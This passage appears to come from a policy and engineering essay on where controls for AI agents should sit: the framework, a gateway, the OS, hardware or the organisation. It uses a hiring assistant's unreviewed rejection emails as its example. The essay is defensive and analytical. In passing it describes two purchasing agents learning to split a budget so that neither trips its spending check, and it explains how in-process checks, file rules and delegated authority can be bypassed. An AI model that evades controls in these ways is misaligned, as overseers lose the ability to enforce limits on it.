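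LangChain is a harder case. It publishes LangGraph for free and sells LangSmith, a platform for running and monitoring agents. Free software can count as placed on the market if its publisher uses it to monetise other services. In its draft guidance of March 2026, the European Commission gave the example of a free VPN that lets users pay for extra servers. It also gave the example of a company that publishes a free programming library and uses it in its own paid products, which it treated as the library's steward. LangGraph works without LangSmith but connects easily to it, so it lies somewhere between the two examples.

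Under the AI Act, the company is already the provider of the whole hiring assistant, so modifying the framework doesn't give it a new role. But the company will depend more on its own engineers, because a fix from the framework's makers may not work in the modified copy. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, whoever publishes the framework and controls its releases remains responsible for it, even if the company contributes its changes to the public project.

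Neither law compensates the 230 applicants. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own, the most likely harms from an unfair rejection. The applicants would normally have to claim against the employer under equality or data protection law.

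### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a policy document, in January 2026. It mainly addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents themselves or buy them. It advises them to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, to decide which actions need human approval, and to test agents before and after release. It also advises organisations that rely on outside suppliers to set out each party's responsibilities in their contracts.

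The advice is voluntary, so it gives the hiring company no right to information from a framework's makers. But it is more specific about agents than the AI Act, and a company could use it as a checklist when comparing frameworks. The advice would be hard to follow with a framework that can't restrict tools or pause for approval.

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. This work affects toolmakers more directly, because frameworks and protocols have to implement any common way to identify an agent or record its authority. NIST can't compel anyone to adopt the results. Large customers can make a standard a condition of purchase, but that has less effect on a project that doesn't sell anything.

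### Is the exemption justified?

The practical case for exempting open-source tools is strong. Anyone can download a framework without telling its makers, so the makers don't know which high-risk systems use it. If 10,000 companies each needed a written agreement that took only an hour, the work would occupy about six people for a year, and many projects don't have six paid staff. Castro argues that even the existing rules could make it harder to bring decentralised open-source projects to the EU.

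Shared software is also valuable to the companies that depend on it. According to a position paper that EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published during the negotiations over the Act, open-source software adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's GDP. Unlike a closed product, open code lets a provider such as the hiring company read, test and repair the approval feature without anyone's permission.

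Critics can reply that few companies, especially small ones, have the staff to inspect every release of a large framework. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that risk management suffers when the law separates responsibility from practical control, and cite US cases of software suppliers passing risks on to users. The AI Act makes the company responsible for human oversight, but the framework's makers control the default settings. Most of the AutoGen applications that Cihon and colleagues examined kept the default settings.

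The exemption also covers more than volunteers. OpenAI and Microsoft publish open-source agent frameworks that can bring customers to their paid models and cloud services. They can afford lawyers and documentation, and the argument about unpaid maintainers doesn't apply to them. Recital 103 seems intended to exclude such businesses, but its meaning is too uncertain for a customer to rely on.

The steward category in the Cyber Resilience Act could be a model for a compromise. Lawmakers could require organisations that support widely used frameworks to document which actions the frameworks' approval and logging features cover, and to announce changes to default settings, without exposing the organisations to fines. This would cost far less than thousands of separate agreements. Lawmakers would still need to define clearly which organisations are covered, which the existing category doesn't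 do. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains in its response, *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026), that the Commission hasn't exempted organisations that give open-source projects only incidental support.

For now, the hiring company has to protect itself. If its model supplier also publishes its agent framework, it can ask for one written agreement that covers both. If the framework comes from someone else, the company can buy support that includes notice of changes to security and approval features. It should also keep the framework on a fixed version and, before installing any update, repeat its morning test with an unreviewed rejection email. If the bug affects that kind of email, the test would reveal it before any of the 230 applicants received one.

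## Which layer should carry which control

If the approval step exists only in the agent framework, a single bug there can let 230 unreviewed rejections through. A second check in front of the email server could have stopped them, although it would have needed some way to tell which emails a recruiter had reviewed. The hiring company can place controls at six layers: the model, the framework, a gateway or hosting platform, the operating system, the hardware and the organisation. (A gateway is a separate program that requests pass through on their way to another system.) For the rejection email to application 4,117, very different information is available at each layer:

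| Layer | What is known there about the email |
|---|---|
| Model | The CV, the instructions and the draft, but not whether the email went out |
| Framework | The tool's name, the address, the full text and the assistant's earlier steps |
| Gateway in front of the email server | The address, the text and the credential used, but earlier steps only if another system passes them on |
| Operating system | That the program opened an encrypted connection to the email server |
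| Hardware | Which program started on the machine, if the processor supports such a check |
| Organisation | Whether the applicant suited the job, and whether the recruiter had time to read the CV |

Controls in the operating system are generally harder for developers and agents to bypass than controls in the framework, but the operating system can't distinguish a rejection from an invitation. Much of the disagreement about where to put governance comes from this trade-off.

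### The case for the framework

An agent framework can inspect the whole tool call before the tool runs. LangChain's approval feature shows the reviewer the tool's name and all its arguments. Since version 1.3.3, developers have also been able to set a condition for approval based on those arguments. In one of LangChain's examples, a database tool runs read-only queries without approval but pauses for anything else. The hiring company could pause emails to applicants but not emails to its own staff. A control on the network would first have to decrypt the traffic and match each message to its application.

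A framework's makers can also build a feature once for everyone who uses the framework. Pausing an agent, saving its state and resuming it a week later is fiddly, and a small company might well do it badly. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit benefits from the same kind of reuse, and by April 2026 Microsoft had connected it to LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Haystack, PydanticAI and several others (Microsoft, 2026).

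Defaults may matter even more. In 2013, Manuel Egele and colleagues examined 11,748 Android apps that used encryption. Nearly half used ECB, a weak mode that encrypts identical blocks of text identically and so leaves patterns visible, because the library chose it when the developer didn't name a mode. Far fewer apps requested ECB by name. Thousands of developers are unlikely to have wanted it, so most probably just accepted the default. The AutoGen applications that Cihon and colleagues scored showed a similar pattern.

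People may be less likely to keep default approval settings than default encryption modes, because they notice approval prompts and find them annoying. Many Claude Code users turn theirs off. But a default also determines what happens when a developer forgets something. LangChain's approval feature pauses only the tools that the developer lists, so if the company forgets to list the email tool, rejections go out unreviewed with no visible sign of a problem. According to Anthropic, the Claude Agent SDK now starts in a mode that denies any call needing approval unless the developer has provided a way to approve it. If the company forgets to add an approval screen there, the assistant can't send any emails, and someone will soon notice.

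### The case against relying on it

Developers don't have to use any of these features. They can leave out the approval step or, in an open-source framework, delete it from the code. The hiring company may want that freedom, but it means the supermarket chain licensing the assistant learns very little from hearing that it runs on LangGraph.

Kaptein and colleagues object that checks inside an agent's own process, which they call "self-regulation", run under the agent's authority, so nobody can audit, update or enforce them separately from the agent. *AgentKernel* (2026) makes the technical version of this argument, that any code in the same process can in principle bypass the governance code. Microsoft's toolkit is open to this objection because Microsoft describes it as adding governance "in the same process" as the agent.

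How much this matters depends on who might bypass the check. The hiring assistant can't run code, so its model has no obvious way to tamper with the framework. But if the recruitment team wants to send rejections by five o'clock, a developer can remove the check in a minute, and the company's security staff may never find out.

If developers rewrote 20 rules for each of three frameworks, they would have to keep 60 pieces of code consistent. Microsoft complains that this approach also leaves a security team with no single place to write or audit the rules.

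A framework also has no information about what an application is for. The same email tool can send newsletters or job rejections, and only the rejections call for a recruiter's review. The framework usually has no information about agents running elsewhere either, which is why Kaptein and colleagues want one policy engine for a whole organisation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes two purchasing agents that learn to split a budget so that neither triggers its own spending check.

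Both critics have a commercial interest in this question. Kaptein's company, Kyvvu, is developing a policy engine, and Microsoft sells cloud services for running agents, although its toolkit is free. Their arguments hold up regardless of their motives, but neither has much reason to dwell on cases where a framework's built-in features are enough.

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) provides some evidence of what frameworks do by default when an attacker fully controls the model's output. The researchers ran a real LangGraph workflow with a script in place of the model. The script requested actions outside its task, and LangGraph carried them out. For CrewAI and AutoGen, the researchers inspected the code that runs tools and found nothing that would have blocked such requests. None of the three frameworks met any of the paper's eight security requirements by default. These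 include making a stolen credential useless to anyone else and preventing an agent from delegating more authority than it has.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents. They acknowledge that none of these frameworks claims to be an authorisation system. Their result also concerns only defaults, so LangGraph may still have a good approval feature that someone has to switch on.

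### Shared specifications and outside checks

A shared specification can save developers from rewriting rules for each framework. With the Agent Control Specification, Microsoft's common format for connecting agents to policy engines, the company would need 20 rules and three adapters instead of 60 pieces of code. But the specification relies on the hooks that each framework provides. If a framework never runs its hook for a certain action, no rule will check that action. The specification also does not prevent a developer from removing the adapter.

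Moving the check outside the agent deals with that problem better. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) proposes a separate program between the agent and the systems that carry out its requests. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent can't choose its own policy, pretend to be another agent or go around the check. The data owner limits what any agent may do, and each agent's own policy can only tighten those limits. In the hiring company, the owner of the salary file might let recruitment software look up pay ranges, and the assistant's policy might limit it to the range for the vacancy it is working on. The paper also explains that permissions on the file aren't enough, because they determine what a credential may do but not what this agent should be doing for this task.

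Dantuluri and Sundi built a similar program, called a broker, in about 160 lines of Python. They simulated 2,000 situations in which one agent delegates work to another and an attacker takes over the second agent. When both agents shared a credential, the attacker could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulation. With the broker, the attacker could perform an average of 1.5. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. This reduction follows almost directly from the design, so the simulation mainly confirms that the code works as intended. The broker can't stop an attacker from misusing the remaining permissions, for example by rejecting the wrong people.

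The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kaptein and colleagues treat it as an engineering choice whether to wrap the tools, build checks into the framework or place them in front of the model, provided that no action can skip the check. Kyvvu's own engine makes the decision, but it connects to agents through LangChain, LangGraph and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and the agent's software has to call it before each step.

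### What the frameworks supply

Darapaneni and colleagues' book, published in October 2026, includes a table of the governance features that five agent frameworks supply and what the deployer has to add. Frameworks change quickly, and their current documentation describes several features missing from the book's table. The version below adds those features and a sixth framework, Microsoft's.

| Framework | Native features, according to Darapaneni and colleagues | Further findings | What the deployer still has to add |
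|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Checks on inputs and outputs, tracing, handoffs | Checks and approvals for individual tools | Checks on every tool with serious effects, limits on authority at handoffs |
| LangGraph | Saved states, pauses before or after a node, replay | Approvals for individual tools through LangChain, with conditions on their arguments | Rules about who may do what, records of where information came from, budgets beyond step limits |
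| CrewAI | Limits on roles, sequential or hierarchical workflows | No authorisation check in the version Dantuluri and Sundi inspected | An identity for each agent, a point where rules are enforced |
| AutoGen and AG2 | Conversation policies, sandboxed code execution | Approvals for individual tools in AG2 | Links between traces from different agents, limits on authority at handoffs |
| Claude Agent SDK | Permissions, limits on capabilities, trust settings for tool servers | Denial of unapproved calls by default, some limits on second agents | A full record from data to action, complete limits on authority across agents |
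| Microsoft Agent Framework | Not in the table | Middleware for runs, model calls and tool calls, approvals for individual tools | The rules themselves |

Approval for individual tools has become fairly standard. AG2's *Approval Required* describes it for AG2, a community version of AutoGen, and recommends it for irreversible actions such as sending emails. Microsoft also uses an email tool as its example of a function that a developer can mark as needing approval, and its middleware can intercept any function call an agent makes. The OpenAI SDK now supplies a mechanism for enforcement on individual actions, but developers have to attach it, so the book's claim that they must add this enforcement themselves is only partly true.

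Where a developer attaches a check determines which agents it covers. OpenAI says that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the hiring company used three agents and the second sent the rejection emails, neither kind of check would cover those emails. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect. For private tool servers, OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* leaves approvals and network boundaries to the developer's own program.

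Darapaneni and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks ensures that an agent passes on no more authority than it has. They illustrate the cost with a simple model. Suppose that at each handoff there is an 8% chance that an agent asks for more authority than it should have, perhaps because of an instruction hidden in a document. If nothing refuses these requests, the chance that a task ends in an unauthorised action after *k* handoffs is

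1 − (1 − 0.08)^*k*.

That gives 8% for one handoff and 48.7% for eight. Refusing 95% of the excessive requests at each handoff reduces the eight-handoff figure to about 3.2%, and adding a check on the final action that stops 90% of the rest brings it to 0.3%. The rates are invented and real handoffs may not be independent, but the model is still a good reason for the hiring company not to use eight agents where two would do.

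The Claude Agent SDK partly limits delegated authority. A second agent can't skip the permission checks unless the main agent does. But if the main agent runs in the default mode, the developer can let the second agent edit files without asking. Organisations can also require approval for certain tools connected through their Claude accounts, and a developer can't override this with a rule that allows the tool. The approval request then normally goes to a function the developer wrote, which could approve everything. This setting therefore guarantees that the request reaches the developer's program, but not that a person answers it.

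### Complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For the hiring company, a rejection email resent after a crash therefore needs the same check as any other.

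Toyoda and colleagues found that a control checks only the actions that pass through the point where it sits. For complete mediation, the control is therefore better placed at a point that every email has to pass through, such as a gateway that holds the only email credential, as the adapter in *Guarded Commits* does. The framework's approval step covers only the emails that the assistant sends through the framework.

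Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because a person's authority can change in the meantime. Agents have this problem with credentials. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the Agent Governance Toolkit doesn't withdraw an agent's credentials between tasks. An assistant given email access to acknowledge an application would still have it while summarising CVs, even though it doesn't need to email anyone for that task. A hosting platform can reduce this risk by issuing credentials that expire after a few minutes.

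Repeating a check can also let a refused action through. LangChain evaluates an approval condition again when a paused agent resumes. If the condition is no longer true, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even if it was a refusal. Suppose the hiring company pauses emails for approval only while a vacancy is open. A recruiter refuses an email on Friday, the vacancy closes over the weekend, and the email goes out when the run resumes on Monday. LangChain's documentation includes a warning that the condition must return the same result both times, but a gateway that required a valid approval would stop the email even if a developer had missed the warning.

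### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark made an argument that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They considered a program that copies a file from one computer to another over a network. The file can be damaged while the first computer reads it from disk, while the network carries it, or while the second computer writes it. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the damage that happens in the network. The program therefore has to compare the finished copy with the original anyway, and once it does, the network doesn't need to be perfect.

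"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT, where programmers relied on a network that checked data on each link between machines. One machine occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data internally, and the link checks missed the error. It corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and the owners had to find the errors by comparing the files with old printouts.

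"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" argues that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the knowledge of the application at the ends of a system. Lower layers can help, for instance by making errors rarer, but they can't fully implement these functions on their own.

Governance controls have the same limitation. Microsoft says its toolkit's audit log records what an agent attempted and whether a rule allowed it, but does not verify that the action succeeded. The log could show that an email for application 4,117 was allowed, even though it bounced because of a typo in the address. To find out whether the applicant received the decision, the company has to check delivery separately, for example by looking for delivery failures. Checks in the framework, gateway or operating system also cannot establish that the decision was right, so someone who understands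 the job has to compare it with the CV.

The two principles are compatible if the company separates gathering facts from enforcing decisions. The framework can supply the email and the steps that led to it, and a recruiter can record a judgement. The gateway then sends the email only if it matches that judgement. The recruiter can do this without understanding how the assistant connects to the email server, and the gateway needs no criteria for choosing a payroll clerk. This division takes more work than a pause in the framework, since someone has to run the gateway and keep the records consistent. For a draft that stays inside the company, a pause in the framework is probably enough.

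### Infrastructure outside the agent

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) extend the case for outside controls beyond a single company. They define "agent infrastructure" as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with their surroundings. They compare training or prompting an agent to teaching someone to drive, and infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. Roads need both because even a well-taught driver can make mistakes and has to share the road with strangers.

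The paper groups its proposals by what they would do:

| Function | Example from the paper | How it could apply to the hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute actions to someone | Binding an agent to a legal identity | An applicant can confirm which company's assistant sent an email |
| Shape interactions | A separate channel for agents' traffic | The company can suspend the assistant's email account while recruiters keep using theirs |
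| Detect and remedy harm | Reversing an agent's actions | The company can restore an applicant's status after a mistaken rejection |

Chan and colleagues point out that some of this infrastructure works even if few others adopt it. The hiring company can review and reverse its assistant's actions without anyone else's cooperation. An identifier for agents, however, is useful only if the people and systems that interact with the agent recognise it. Frameworks could help spread such standards, since a single release can add an identifier to thousands of applications.

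The paper lists proposals without testing them. It acknowledges that AI companies may hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn them money. This concern applies to frameworks too, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish agent frameworks and sell the models that the agents use. The boundary between agent and infrastructure is also less clear than the traffic analogy suggests. Chan and colleagues count a framework's basic scaffolding as part of the agent, but also cite agent frameworks as places where some kind of oversight layer already exists.

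### From the model to the management

**Model training** is the only layer that can change which actions the assistant attempts. A supplier can train a model to be less likely to follow instructions hidden in a CV, and every application that uses the model benefits. But training offers no guarantee. The hiring company can only choose between models and test them, and it cannot influence the next version.

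A company can use the **operating system** to limit which files and networks a program can reach. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) argues that isolation belongs here because it works independently of the agent's language processing. Text in a CV that manipulates the model can't change a file permission. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule in the Claude Agent SDK against writing to a certain folder blocks the agent's file tools and some shell commands, but the agent can still run a script that opens files itself and writes to the folder. Anthropic therefore refers developers to a sandbox that the operating system enforces. For the hiring assistant, such limits mostly protect against future changes, such as someone adding a tool for running code.

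**Hardware** can support the other layers. Some processors can confirm to an outsider which program started, and a security chip can hold the log's signing key so that administrators can't copy it. Either could help an auditor who doesn't trust the company. Physical machines depend on hardware much more. In Microsoft's example, a warehouse robot's command to move passes every rule even though a person is standing at the destination. Microsoft's toolkit has no spatial awareness, so the robot needs its own sensors and an emergency stop.

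People in the **organisation** decide what the technical controls are for. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an automatic stop is a decision like any other, so a governance body, not a developer, should set the condition that triggers it. If the assistant stops after 50 rejections for one vacancy in an hour, for example, recruitment and legal staff should choose the limit and developers should implement it. Managers can also make every other layer useless, even a flawless gateway, by giving recruiters only ten seconds to check each email.

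### Dividing up the hiring assistant's controls

The following division assumes that the hiring company runs a gateway in front of its email server, and that the people who administer the gateway don't also develop the assistant. In a small company, the same two engineers may do both and could then switch off nearly every control in the table. Such a company would gain more from an outside witness for its logs than from another technical layer.

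| Requirement | Best layer for observing it | Best layer for enforcing it | Who can switch the control off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reviews every rejection | Framework, which has the email and the earlier steps | Gateway, which holds the only email credential | Gateway administrators |
| Salaries stay out of emails | Framework, which has the sequence of steps | Hosting platform, by giving the assistant only a "yes" or "no" about pay | Platform administrators |
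| The log is complete and unaltered | Framework, with the email server's records as a comparison | Hosting platform, with a separate log store and an outside witness | Developers can stop the entries, and log administrators can delete them, but the comparison or the witness would reveal either |
| Rejected applicants' CVs disappear after six months | Hosting platform, which stores the copies | Hosting platform, through its deletion settings | Platform administrators |
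| The assistant ignores instructions hidden in CVs | Framework, which has the CV's text | Model, though without a guarantee | The model's supplier, or the company if it changes models |
| The matching model protects its training data | Framework, through the training library's privacy accounting | Framework, through private training | The matching model's developers |
| The assistant can't reach unrelated files or networks | Operating system | Operating system | Server administrators |
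| Recruiters can stop the assistant quickly | Organisation, where recruiters notice the errors | Gateway, by suspending the assistant's credential | Gateway administrators |
| The ranking treats applicants fairly | Organisation, by comparing results across groups | Organisation, by refusing to release a version that fails | Management |
| Recruiters have time to disagree with the assistant | Organisation | Organisation, through staffing and authority | Management |
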